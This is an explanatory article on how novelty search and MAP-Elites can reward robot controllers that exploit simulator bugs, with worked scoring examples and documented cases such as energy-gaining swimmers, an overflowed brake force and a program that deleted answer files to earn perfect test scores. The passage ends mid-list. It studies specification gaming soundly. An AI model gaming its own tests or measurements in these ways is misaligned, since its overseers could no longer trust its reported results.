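# Why searching for novel behaviour can reward breaking the simulator

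## What do novelty search and quality-diversity search reward?

Novelty search and quality-diversity search are evolutionary algorithms, which copy candidate solutions with random changes, test the copies, and select some of them as parents for the next round. Engineers use them when they can test a design but have no formula for a good one, as with the gait of a legged robot. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm gives each candidate a fitness score for how well it performed the task, and the fittest candidates become parents. Novelty search ignores fitness and rewards candidates for producing outcomes unlike those of earlier candidates. Quality-diversity search uses fitness only to compare candidates that behave alike, and it produces a large collection of solutions instead of a single best one.

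Much of the testing happens in simulation, because a physics simulator usually runs far faster than the real machine. The algorithm therefore rewards behaviour based only on a few numbers that a program recorded about a simulated robot.

### From mutation to archive

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Each controller is a small neural network with two inputs, one per foot, that indicate whether the foot is touching the ground. Its outputs specify target angles for the hips and knees. The algorithm makes a new controller by copying a parent network and changing the copy at random, occasionally adding a connection or a neuron.

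The simulator runs the new controller for 15 simulated seconds, or until the robot falls. Once a second, the program records the offset of the robot's centre of mass from its starting point along two horizontal axes, squaring each offset but keeping its sign. If the robot falls early, the program fills the remaining readings with the position where it fell. The resulting thirty numbers are the controller's *behaviour descriptor*. The descriptor leaves out the robot's posture, the forces on its legs and whether a foot sank into the floor.

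The set of all possible descriptors, together with a distance between them, is the *behaviour space*. The novelty score of a candidate x is its average distance to its nearest neighbours in that space:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x, and the experimenter picks k. (The paper prints the sum from i = 0, apparently by mistake, since its text describes an average over k neighbours.) Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, used the sum of squared differences as the distance, and drew neighbours from both the current population and an archive of earlier candidates.

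For example, with k = 3 and unsquared distances in metres, a controller whose three nearest neighbours lie 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres away scores 0.3. If a fault in the collision code throws another robot forty metres clear of anything the search has produced, its three nearest neighbours all lie about forty metres away, so it scores about 40. The formula has no term for how the robot got there. Squaring the distances, as Lehman and Stanley did, widens the gap, since a point a hundred times as far away then scores ten thousand times as much.

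A candidate whose score exceeds a threshold, ρ_min, enters the archive permanently. The threshold started at 1.0 in the walking experiment. Later candidates that land near an archived one score less, which makes the search less likely to return to areas it has already visited. But with k = 15, a candidate that lands exactly on a single earlier outlier still has fourteen distant neighbours, so its score drops by only a fifteenth. Roughly fifteen candidates have to land in the same spot before novelty there is gone. Meanwhile, the highest scorers become parents, so the search breeds variants of whatever produced the strange reading.

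Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that much of what novelty search rewards is useless in itself. For example, a biped earns a reward for falling over in a new way. They argued that the simple ways of falling soon run out, and that eventually the robot can only do something new by staying up. In 50 runs, novelty search evolved controllers that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the same evolutionary algorithm rewarded distance instead.

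### Why ignore the objective?

The case for not rewarding walking when the goal is a walking robot rests on what Lehman and Stanley call deception. A fitness function is deceptive when following it leads the search away from the solution. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which a score for the distance between the fingers would penalize.

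Lehman and Stanley's cleanest test is a maze, where a simulated robot with six distance sensors and a rough compass towards the goal has a fixed time to drive from a start point to an end point. The fitness function rewards ending close to the goal. In the harder of two mazes, dead ends lead close to the goal and the true route passes through areas of much lower fitness, so a search that follows fitness tends to get stuck in the dead ends. For novelty search, the descriptor was only the robot's final position. Each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations, with the same underlying algorithm and settings, and a control assigned fitness at random.

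Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of the 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. Fitness-based search, which rewarded closeness to the goal, solved it in 3 runs, no better than random selection, which solved it in 4. On the easier maze, novelty search and fitness-based search both succeeded every time, but fitness-based search needed about three times as many evaluations.

These results show that a plausible-looking objective can be useless for guiding a search. They don't show how often that happens, because Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better". Novelty search's success also depended on the maze's outer walls and on the behaviour descriptor. When Lehman and Stanley opened two of the walls, novelty search almost always failed. When they used distance to the goal as the descriptor instead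 of final position, robots in quite different parts of the maze could look identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

If the descriptor records only final position, a robot that drives around a wall also has the same descriptor as one that slips through it because of a collision fault, provided they stop at the same point. Novelty search treats the two as the same behaviour. If no robot has yet reached that point by a legitimate route, the one that slips through receives the full reward. The experiment did not set out to study this effect.

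### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not reward performance, and for many purposes a set of behaviours that are merely different is not much use. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, define quality-diversity search by what it produces, which is a large collection of solutions that covers the behaviour space and is as diverse and high-performing as possible. A walking robot, for instance, needs gaits for every direction and for both slow and fast travel, and a search for the fastest gait would discard most of them. Each test therefore has to return both a descriptor and a fitness score. According to Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, the descriptor typically describes how a candidate solves the problem, and the fitness measures how well it does so.

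The best-known algorithm of this family is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in full. The user picks a fitness measure and a few descriptor dimensions, such as a robot's height and weight, and cuts the behaviour space into a grid of cells. Each cell is a niche with room for one candidate. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates and then repeats a short loop:

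1. Pick an occupied cell at random, each with equal chance.
2. Copy the candidate in it and mutate the copy.
3. Simulate the copy and record its descriptor and its fitness.
4. Find the cell to which the descriptor belongs.
5. If that cell is empty, store the copy there. If it already has an occupant, keep whichever of the two is fitter and discard the other.

The last step creates the pressure towards novelty. The first candidate to reach an empty cell is always kept, however low its fitness, and can become a parent at once. After that, only a candidate with higher fitness can replace it. A behaviour that depends on a bug can therefore enter the archive either because its unusual descriptor places it in an empty cell or because its inflated fitness exceeds that of a cell's current occupant.

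Mouret and Clune also note that some cells may stay empty however long the search runs, for example because physical laws rule out a robot of that height and weight. But a simulated robot only has to obey the simulator's physics. Where that physics is wrong, the search may fill a cell that no real robot could occupy, and that cell will look like any other on the finished map.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, had earlier combined the two pressures differently. Their method keeps the novelty score and adds a second score that compares a candidate's performance only with that of its nearest neighbours, without using fixed cells. It selects parents on both scores from a population that it maintains alongside the archive, whereas in MAP-Elites the grid is the archive, the population and the result.

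Later work has changed how candidates compete more than what is measured. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that MAP-Elites and its archive-based relatives can all be written as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with one extra step, which adjusts each candidate's fitness according to its neighbours in behaviour space. The paper's own version favours candidates that either outperform their neighbours or lie far from anything better. The term "quality-diversity" is also used loosely. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) counts plain novelty search as a quality-diversity method, although it has no measure of quality.

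MAP-Elites is still widely used, both in robotics and elsewhere. *DEI* (2026) applies it to "warriors", small programs that fight one another in a shared computer memory. One axis of the grid is the fraction of memory that a warrior touches during a battle, and the other is its code length multiplied by its average lifespan. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a variant of MAP-Elites that adds a yes-or-no test of whether a candidate achieved the task, and prefers successful candidates as parents. The paper identifies the choice of success test, fitness and descriptor as the main difficulty in designing such a search, and this choice ordinarily takes expert judgement. A success test gives the designer another way to exclude nonsense, but its code can also contain faults.

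### Which surprises count as exploits?

People who run these searches tell many stories about unexpected results. The stories mix cases that need different responses, so it helps to distinguish three terms.

A *simulator exploit* is a behaviour whose recorded outcome depends on an error in the simulated physics and would not occur in reality. In a hypothetical example, a robot wedges its foot into the floor, and the physics engine flings it across the room while correcting the overlap.

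An *evaluation exploit* is a solution that gets its score or descriptor through a fault in the code or model that measures it. For example, a controller crashes the logging routine, so the script that computes distance travelled writes 9999.

An *unintended valid solution* is a behaviour that the designer did not foresee but that would work on a real machine. For example, a robot arm that was supposed to carry a ball to a bin might instead knock it down a ramp into the bin.

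One can tell these cases apart by imagining what a repair would change. If the physics were corrected, the flung robot would stay where it is. If the measuring script were corrected, the robot that crashed the log would move exactly as before but lose its 9999. The ball would still roll into the bin after both repairs, because there is no bug to fix, though a designer may dislike that result and rewrite the task to forbid it. The same is true of a six-legged robot that kept its feet off the ground by walking on its elbows.

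*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the main collection of such stories, sorts them differently. It groups 32 first-hand anecdotes largely by how each result departed from what the experimenter intended or expected. Its "misspecified fitness functions" group includes simulated creatures that grew tall and toppled over instead of walking. A real tower would topple too, so this report counts that as an unintended valid solution. The same group includes an evaluation exploit, in which an evolved program deleted the files holding the correct answers and the test then gave it and its peers perfect scores. The "unintended debugging" group includes clear simulator exploits, such as swimming creatures that twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the numerical integration drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues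 chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes are good evidence that all these things happen but can't show how often.

### What would "more exploits" mean?

The claim that novelty pressure leads to more exploits can mean at least three things, and a search can score high on one and low on another.

Suppose two MAP-Elites runs each fill 5,000 cells. In run A, the search finds one bug, the foot that wedges into the floor. By varying the angle and timing, it produces robots that land in 1,000 different places and so fill 1,000 cells. In run B, the search finds eight unrelated bugs, each of which fills one cell. B has eight times as many distinct bugs as A, but A has 1,000 archive entries that rely on a bug and B has only 8.

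Which count matters depends on the user's goal. A developer who wants to repair the simulator would much prefer run B, but an engineer who plans to load the archive onto a real robot should worry about run A, where one in five stored behaviours is worthless. Raw counts of entries also depend on the grid. Halving the width of the cells along both axes of a two-dimensional map may make the same bug fill four times as many cells, so the share of the archive is a safer measure.

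The remaining reading is search effort, meaning the share of all simulations that the algorithm uses on candidates that rely on a bug. In MAP-Elites this share is linked to the archive, because every occupied cell has the same chance of supplying the next parent. Once run A has reached the state described, about a fifth of its new candidates have a parent that relies on the bug; in run B the figure is under 0.2 per cent. But the archive is only a rough guide to search effort. A mutation can remove the exploit or introduce it, and a run may simulate thousands of variants of one exploit and discard nearly all of them because they fall into the same cell, in which case the finished archive understates the effort used on the bug. The link is weaker still in novelty search, where the parents are the candidates with the highest novelty scores at that moment. A newly found bug can take up much of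 the search until the behaviour space around it fills up, yet leave only a few entries in the archive.

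## Why can a simulator bug be the cheapest route to a new outcome?

Lehman and Stanley raised the worry that their search, which rewards anything new, could wander indefinitely without finding anything useful, because there is no end of new things. Their "main reason for optimism" was that the task limits what can happen. Physics and the robot's own body, for example, restrict how a two-legged robot can move. Many controllers also lead to the same result. If the descriptor is the place where the robot finishes, all the controllers that bring it there count as one behaviour, so an endless supply of possible networks produces a manageable number of outcomes.

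Experience fits this account. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. Lehman and Stanley's search almost always failed once they opened two walls of the maze.

In a simulator, physical limits hold only if the code enforces them correctly. Suppose a robot can walk at most 10 metres in the time allowed, but a fault in the collision code can throw it up to 100 metres. The range of distances it can reach is then ten times as large, and walking can't produce any of the added outcomes.

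The argument that novelty search will seek out such faults has five premises:

1. The descriptor records an outcome and not its cause.
2. The reward rises with distance from past outcomes.
3. Ordinary outcomes lose their value as the archive fills.
4. Some bugs yield outcomes that correct physics forbids.
5. Mutation reaches some of those bugs sooner than it reaches the next real skill.

If all five hold, the search needs fewer mutations to find a behaviour that exploits a bug than to find an equally rewarding one that doesn't. The claims about the descriptor, the distance and the archive follow mostly from the definition of the algorithm. Whether a simulator contains suitable bugs, and how soon mutation finds them, depends on the simulator and the robot.

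### An outcome without its cause

*Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space* (2019) describes two steps that turn a simulated run into its descriptor. Sensors first turn the system's states into observations, which may leave out part of the state. A function, usually written by hand by the designer, then reduces the observations to a few features. Either step can discard the information that a foot has sunk into the floor.

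Richer recordings have the same problem. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) compresses a video of each simulated run into a vector and measures novelty by comparing vectors. A video contains far more information than a final position, but it would show a robot flying through the air without showing the faulty simulator code that launched it.

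Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) note in a footnote to *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that the function that turns a genome into a descriptor also depends on the robot's starting state, the length of the test and the environment. They treat all of these as constant, as the algorithm does. In a simulation, the environment includes the simulator's bugs. The function therefore combines what the robot did with what the simulator got wrong, and the algorithm has no access to either separately.

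A designer can weaken this premise by recording something closer to the cause of the outcome, such as the forces on the feet. But a strange reading on any added measurement also counts as new.

### What a 100-metre throw earns

Novelty search satisfies the distance premise by definition, and recent versions still do. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) scores a candidate by how sparse its neighbourhood is in behaviour space.

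Suppose the descriptor is the distance travelled, k is 3, and the archive holds eleven robots that covered 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 metres. A robot that walks 5.5 metres without exploiting a glitch has two neighbours half a metre away and a third 1.5 metres away, so it scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 0.83. One that sets a record of 11 metres in the same way scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2. If a glitch then throws a robot 100 metres, its nearest neighbours are at 10, 9 and 8 metres, and it scores (90 + 91 + 92) / 3 = 91.

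The table shows what happens to the bug as its results enter the archive. The last column gives the score the same robot would get from a fitness function that rewards distance.

| Result | Added to the archive so far | Novelty score | Distance as fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 m walk | nothing | 0.83 | 5.5 |
| 11 m walk | nothing | 2 | 11 |
| 100 m throw | nothing | 91 | 100 |
| 101 m throw | 100 m | 61.3 | 101 |
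| 100.5 m throw | 100, 101 and 102 m | 0.83 | 100.5 |
| 200 m throw | 100, 101 and 102 m | 99 | 200 |

After one throw has entered the archive, a second that lands a metre farther on still scores 61.3, because only one of its three neighbours is close. Once the archive holds three throws, a robot that lands among them scores 0.83, the same as the legitimate 5.5-metre walk. Repeating the same throw no longer gives a high score, but throwing the robot farther still does, and a 200-metre throw scores even more than the first throw did.

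A bug keeps earning novelty rewards for longer if its effect varies. If it always throws the robot 100 metres, the result stops being novel after a few archive entries. But if slight changes in foot angle can produce longer throws, each longer throw earns another reward, unless the designer clips the descriptor at some maximum.

Walking is as novel after the glitch throws some robots as it was before. An 11-metre walk still scores 2, because its nearest neighbours are still the robots at 10, 9 and 8 metres. The thrown robots affect the walker only if they take its place among the parents.

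That protection comes from using nearest neighbours, and other measures of novelty lack it. Doncieux and colleagues also tested a rule that scores an outcome by its distance from the edge of the convex hull of past outcomes (the smallest region without dents that contains them all). The score is positive outside the hull and negative inside it. In the example, one 100-metre throw would stretch the hull to cover everything from 0 to 100 metres. The 11-metre walk, which would have scored +1 before the throw, would then score −11.

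MAP-Elites, by contrast, does not reward distance. Filling an empty cell is worth the same whether the cell lies next to an occupied one or ninety metres away, so a bug that produces an extreme result has no advantage over one that produces a modest result.

### Why 91 may be worth no more than 2

In many versions of novelty search, the gap between a score of 91 and a score of 2 has no effect. The algorithm published by Doncieux and colleagues pools the current population with its offspring, calculates each candidate's novelty and keeps a fixed number of the most novel. In their maze experiment, it kept 100 of 300 candidates. If the thrown robot and the 11-metre walker both rank in the top 100, both survive, and nothing in the published algorithm gives the thrown robot more offspring. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) describes the same kind of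 selection, in which the policies with the highest novelty form the next generation.

Selection by rank thus guarantees a place to an extreme outlier without letting it take over. (An algorithm that hands out offspring in proportion to score is another matter. There the thrown robot would get about 45 times as many as the walker.)

Candidates also count as one another's neighbours, which further limits the exploit. Doncieux and colleagues measure novelty against the archive, the current population and the new offspring together. Suppose four robots in one generation land within a metre of each other, near the 100-metre mark. With k = 3, each has three neighbours less than a metre away, so each scores below 1 and ranks behind the 11-metre walker, even before any of the four has entered the archive.

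Selecting by rank gives much less protection against a bug with an adjustable effect. If mutation can produce throws of 100, 130, 160 and 190 metres, the robots land far enough apart that each remains novel and outranks every robot that walks without the bug. With enough such variants, robots using the bug could take most of the hundred places. The number of well-separated outcomes a bug can produce therefore matters much more than how far away any one of them is.

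### Ordinary outcomes wear out, and so do exploits

Lehman and Stanley relied on the third premise when they argued that a biped would run out of new ways to fall. The same process appears in the 2025 work on robot swarms, where solutions with high scores early in the search become less novel in later generations, so the algorithm has to test new genomes.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* reports an experiment showing that this process depends on continually updating the set of past behaviours used for comparison. Novelty search first ran normally for a number of generations to build up that set. The experimenters then replaced the population with random individuals and either kept updating the set or froze it. Both searches immediately got much worse at producing varied offspring. The search with the changing set quickly recovered, but the one with the frozen set did not, because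 it kept selecting whatever was novel relative to the same old behaviours.

In the example, every 100-metre throw would score 91 if the archive were frozen. The exploit's score falls only because the algorithm adds these throws to the archive and compares later throws with them.

Some implementations do this slowly or incompletely. A designer can archive offspring at random instead of archiving the most novel ones. When Doncieux and colleagues did so, individuals tended to stay in the population longer and to land closer to their parents. They explain that a very novel individual no longer enters the archive automatically, so it can remain novel for a while. A robot that depends on a bug could remain novel for the same reason.

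The archive may also be too small. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) note that searching for neighbours slows as the archive grows, so in practice the user has to limit its size. They discarded entries from their own archives at random. If the throws at 100, 101 and 102 metres are discarded this way, and no similar robot remains in the population, the next 100-metre throw scores 91 again.

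Even with a complete archive, novelty search returns to areas it has visited before once it has reached the boundaries of the space, because some areas are always more thinly covered than others. Doncieux and colleagues found that the search kept moving in this way long after it had explored the whole space. The reward for an ordinary outcome therefore falls as its surroundings fill up, but it can rise again relative to the reward for other outcomes. The search likewise leaves a region full of exploits when it becomes crowded and comes back when everything else is more crowded.

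### Which bugs open up forbidden outcomes?

The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes an example of such a bug. Karl Sims's simulated creatures learned to knock the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a collision error that shot them into the air far higher than they could have jumped.

But many bugs have no such effect. Lehman and colleagues also describe *NERO*, a video game in which players train robots by evolution and place walls for them to walk around. The robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a fault in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls. Robots could also reach the other side without the bug, by walking around. If the descriptor were final position, the climbers would get credit only until robots that didn't use the bug reached the same spot. The same is true of a maze robot that slips through a wall.

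Novelty pressure favours bugs that produce otherwise impossible outcomes over bugs that are shortcuts to ordinary ones. A shortcut loses its value once legitimate behaviours reach the same outcome. Legitimate behaviours can't reach the impossible outcomes, so only other exploits can make those less novel.

The bug's impossible result must also show up in the descriptor. A bug that reports zero force on a robot's joints puts the robot in a new region of behaviour space if the descriptor records force. If the descriptor records only position, the bug doesn't affect the robot's novelty, though it might still earn a high score from a fitness function that penalises strain.

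### Does mutation find the bug before the next skill?

The argument depends most on its last premise, which no definition can settle. For example, a simulator may contain a bug that throws robots 100 metres, but triggering it may take a series of contacts so precise that it never occurs in any run.

Sometimes the search finds the bug first. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They worked by creating a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a very gentle landing. Producing an enormous force takes much less skill than braking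 smoothly. The wall-climbing wiggle in *NERO* was also easy to find, since the robots evolved it consistently.

Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often functionally simpler than doing what the experimenter intended. But a collection of surprising cases can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the searches that never reached a simulator's bugs. The cases above also come from searches that rewarded performance, so they don't show how soon novelty search would have found the same bugs.

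For Feldt's algorithm, the alternative to exploiting the overflow was a good braking policy, but for novelty search, the alternative to exploiting a bug is any other new outcome, including a new way to fall over. At the start of a run, these outcomes are plentiful and take almost no skill, so even an easy bug has many easy alternatives. The bug becomes the easiest option later, when the simple legitimate outcomes are no longer new and the next one requires something like a coordinated step.

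The order in which a search tries controllers also affects the result. Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, a method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so that simple behaviours come before complex ones. They considered this an advantage, partly because the most complex behaviours are often irregular and chaotic and are better left until last. But NEAT orders controllers by network size, and a small network can produce a very strange outcome. Suppose that driving one knee to its limit at full force triggers a collision fault. A network with a single strong connection can do that, while walking requires the two legs to alternate, so NEAT would probably reach the fault first. If the fault instead requires a well-timed sequence of movements, the same ordering would delay its discovery.

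Software testing offers some indirect evidence on whether novelty pressure takes a search into places it would otherwise miss. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) added novelty as a secondary criterion to Neatest, a tool that evolves networks to test games written in the programming language Scratch. The share of program blocks that the tests ran rose from 79.52 to 82.73 per cent in one game and from 45.79 to 47.99 per cent in another. In the first game, the original method had got stuck on a plateau, and novelty helped it choose among many candidates with similar scores. The gains are modest, and the researchers had picked these two games because they expected novelty to help. The percentages also measure how much code the tests reached, not how many faults they found. A search has to reach faulty code before it can exploit the fault, but the result doesn't show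 whether a search would reach that code before learning to play well.

### Sensitive bugs make good parents

Genomes that exploit some bugs may also do well under novelty pressure because of the descendants they produce. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* compares novelty search with fitness-based and random selection in a simple mathematical problem, a maze and a task where a robot arm pushes a ball. Under novelty search, individuals did not stay in the population for long, and children landed much farther from their parents in behaviour space than under the other two methods. The proposed explanation is that a lineage survives only if its children land somewhere novel, and the area around each parent is filling up. Selection therefore favours genomes whose mutated copies spread widely.

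When a bug magnifies small differences, a parent that exploits it produces offspring with widely varying outcomes. If shifting a foot by a degree changes the length of a throw by twenty metres, nearly every mutated copy lands in a new place without gaining any skill. The offspring of a walker that doesn't use the bug mostly walk about as far as their parent did, or fall. The experiments did not use a faulty simulator, but the mechanism suggests that novelty search would favour sensitive exploits as parents, as well as rewarding them when they are first discovered.

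The same mechanism works against fragile bugs. Doncieux and colleagues discuss earlier studies, including one on biped walking, in which novelty search produced less adaptable populations than fitness-based search. They suspect that solutions in those tasks were so fragile that mutated copies rarely got from one novel area to another. An exploit that stops working after almost any mutation would have the same problem. The bugs that benefit most keep working when the controller changes slightly but produce a different result each time.

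### What an objective rewards instead

Searching for a high score does not remove the incentive to exploit bugs. It changes which bugs are worth exploiting, and for how long.

Novelty search rewards a wider range of bugs than a fitness function that measures distance travelled forwards. Under that fitness function, a bug raises fitness only if it moves the robot forwards, and a glitch that throws the robot 100 metres backwards gives it the worst fitness in the population. Under novelty search, with a descriptor that distinguishes forwards from backwards, the same throw scores (100 + 101 + 102) / 3 = 101 against the original archive, more than the forward throw. Falling through the floor or spinning at an impossible speed can also count as novel if the descriptor registers it, whether or not it helps the robot walk.

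Unlike novelty, fitness doesn't fall when a behaviour is repeated. In the table, the robot thrown 100.5 metres has a novelty score of just 0.83 after three similar throws, but its fitness is 100.5 however many others have done the same. The fitness-based searches of Doncieux and colleagues always kept the best individuals found so far. Once they had found the goal, the distance between parents and children fell sharply and the age of the individuals rose sharply, because nothing displaced the old winners. If the winner depends on a bug, a population selected this way will keep exploiting it.

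*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) found a similar contrast when mapping the behaviours each method had explored. Fitness-based evolution typically covered only a narrow region, while all the versions of novelty search spread out more evenly. A fitness-based run may therefore reveal one exploit very clearly to someone looking for faults, since the best robot in the population relies on it. Novelty search may find several exploits, but each could be one entry among hundreds, with no high score to draw attention to it.

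### How much of the search goes to impossible outcomes?

*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) argues that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This is a substantial claim because the algorithm can only choose genomes, and the relationship between genomes and behaviours is complicated. Biped robots with randomly chosen controllers, for example, would mostly fall over near the start.

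Suppose the claim is right, and let V_real be the size of the region that honest behaviours can reach and V_bug the size of the region that only a bug can reach. The long-run share of samples in the second region is then

V_bug / (V_real + V_bug)

In the running example, robots that don't exploit the bug cover 0 to 10 metres. If the bug can produce every distance from 10 to 100 metres, 90 per cent of the samples will eventually fall where no real robot could go. If the descriptor is instead the final position on a flat floor, and robots can walk or be thrown in any direction, the region reachable without the bug is a disc with a radius of 10 metres inside one with a radius of 100. It makes up a hundredth of the area, so the bug's share rises to 99 per cent. Each further independent dimension in which the bug extends the range tenfold cuts the share reachable without it by another factor of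 ten. Descriptors with many numbers don't always shrink that share so quickly, because the numbers are often linked. For example, a robot's position at one second restricts where it can be at the next.

The estimate depends on the bug being able to throw robots to every distance in its region. If it can only throw them between 100 and 101 metres, it adds one metre to the ten that robots can cover without it, and its share falls to about 9 per cent. The formula also leaves out robots that use the bug but land within 10 metres, which robots can reach without it. Their number depends on how easily mutation produces robots that use the bug and robots that don't, not on the size of the region.

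Real runs may also not spread uniformly. Salehi and colleagues tested this in an artificial behaviour space shaped like a spiral, where the results of unbiased exploration can be calculated exactly. They ran novelty search 20 times in each of four set-ups, without an archive. In one set-up, the algorithm measured distance along the curve and mutations favoured neither direction, and the search covered the whole spiral. The other three set-ups used straight-line distance, mutations that pushed outwards, or both, and none covered the whole spiral. When mutations pushed outwards, the search got trapped around the outer edge.

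An archive of unlimited size corrected the bias. The population moved outwards, turned back towards the centre as the outer part filled up, and repeated this with smaller and smaller swings. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries were too small to bring it all the way back, and consistent success required more than 1,000 entries. A spiral is very different from a robot simulator, but extreme exploits tend to lie at the outer edge of behaviour space, so a run with a small archive and similar biases could give them even more than the share that uniform sampling predicts.

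Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, raises the opposite possibility, that the search may stop spreading long before it has covered the space. He ran a simplified novelty search in an unlimited five-dimensional space for 500 generations, with 50 runs per configuration, and measured how well the archive covered the space and how efficiently its points were packed. Coverage stopped improving while the packing measure kept rising, which he interprets as the archive filling in its interior instead of finding anything new. This happened sooner when the algorithm kept a separate population of parents, as ordinary novelty search does, than when it drew parents from the archive. His interpretation calls for caution because he defines packing by the distance between the closest pair of points but says he estimated it from the most distant pair. That estimate would also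 rise if the archive were still getting wider.

If novelty search stalls in this way, it might never reach a distant region full of exploits. However, Wiegand's set-up leaves out the sudden jumps that make bugs dangerous. He measured distance between genomes, and each mutation changed them only slightly, so the search could only move outwards in small steps. In a robot simulator, one small mutation can trigger a fault that moves the descriptor ninety metres. Wiegand also suggests preventing the stall by choosing more parents from the leading edge of the archive, but in a simulator with such a fault, the robots there would be the ones that the fault had thrown.

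## Does searching for novelty find more bugs than searching for a high score?

The best-known simulator exploits came from evolution that rewarded performance. The designers wanted fast swimmers, high jumpers and safe aircraft landings, and evolution found the bugs because exploiting them raised the score. Exploits therefore do not require novelty pressure, but controlled comparisons are needed to tell whether it produces more of them.

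### How four famous exploits worked

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The error is tiny for slow movements but builds up for fast ones. A weight bouncing on a spring shows why. Without friction, a real spring and weight keep the same total energy, but Euler's method multiplies that energy at every step by

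1 + (ωh)²

Here h is the step length in seconds, and ω is the oscillation speed in radians per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second and ω = 1, the weight gains about 1 per cent in energy over one second. Over the same time, its energy is multiplied by 2.7 at ω = 10 and by about fifty at ω = 20. Swimming is more complicated than bouncing on a spring, but Sims's creatures gained energy from the same kind of error by twitching small body parts very fast.

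Sims's jumpers got their height from a fault in the collision code, which flung them upwards when they knocked two corners of their bodies together. After he fixed such faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step according to the number of cells. Bodies with more cells were assumed to be less stable, so they were simulated in finer steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a coarse step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps without triggering the collision code, and the physics engine pushed them out again with an upward force. That push added energy from nowhere, which made the robots vibrate quickly across the ground.

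This trick depends heavily on the length of the time step. A cell falling at 1 metre per second sinks up to 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond step and up to 1 centimetre in a 10-millisecond step. If the corrective force acts like a spring, the deeper overlap releases a hundred times as much energy. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

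Robert Feldt evolved a simulated aircraft brake that produced a force so large that the stored number rolled over to zero. The error was in the formula for the force when the aircraft's hook catches the cable. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, so a force of zero earned a perfect score. Feldt suspected the simulator only after he could find no mistake in the evolutionary algorithm.

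Another case in the same collection shows that evolution can exploit a model again after it has been repaired. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They used the physicists' well-tested energy model as the fitness function. Evolution placed all the atoms on the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid that, and evolution then found another very low-energy arrangement that violated a different physical law. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

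### Why the stories give no rates

Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes from researchers who answered a call on mailing lists. Nobody recorded how many experiments ran without incident, so we can't calculate how often incidents happened.

The missing total matters for the comparison between fitness and novelty because fitness functions are, according to Lehman and colleagues, the most common approach to practical problems. Suppose that 900 research projects used a fitness function and 5 per cent of them ran into a simulator exploit, while 100 projects used novelty search and 20 per cent of them did. The field would have 45 stories about fitness functions and 20 about novelty search, even though novelty search was four times as likely to hit a bug. These figures are invented, and other invented figures could just as easily show the opposite.

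Exploits are also easier to notice when they come with a suspiciously high score, as Feldt's did, so the stories may leave out many exploits that novelty search found.

### Testing trained policies for failures

Most controlled comparisons look for faults other than simulator bugs. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) searched for starting situations that lead a trained policy to a fault, meaning that it crashes or breaks a rule. (A policy is the program, often a neural network, that chooses an agent's actions.) The policy and the simulator stayed the same throughout. Such faults would occur even in a simulator that worked perfectly, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about simulator exploits.

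They used three standard tasks. In Lunar Lander, the search varied the initial push on a spacecraft. In Bipedal Walker, it varied the obstacles in front of a walking robot, and in Taxi, the positions of a taxi, its passenger and the destination on a grid. They compared four methods:

- random testing
- MDPFuzz, a dedicated tool that mutates starting situations and favours those that lead to low scores or unfamiliar sequences of states
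- novelty search
- MAP-Elites, with its fitness reversed so that a situation counted as better the worse the policy did in it

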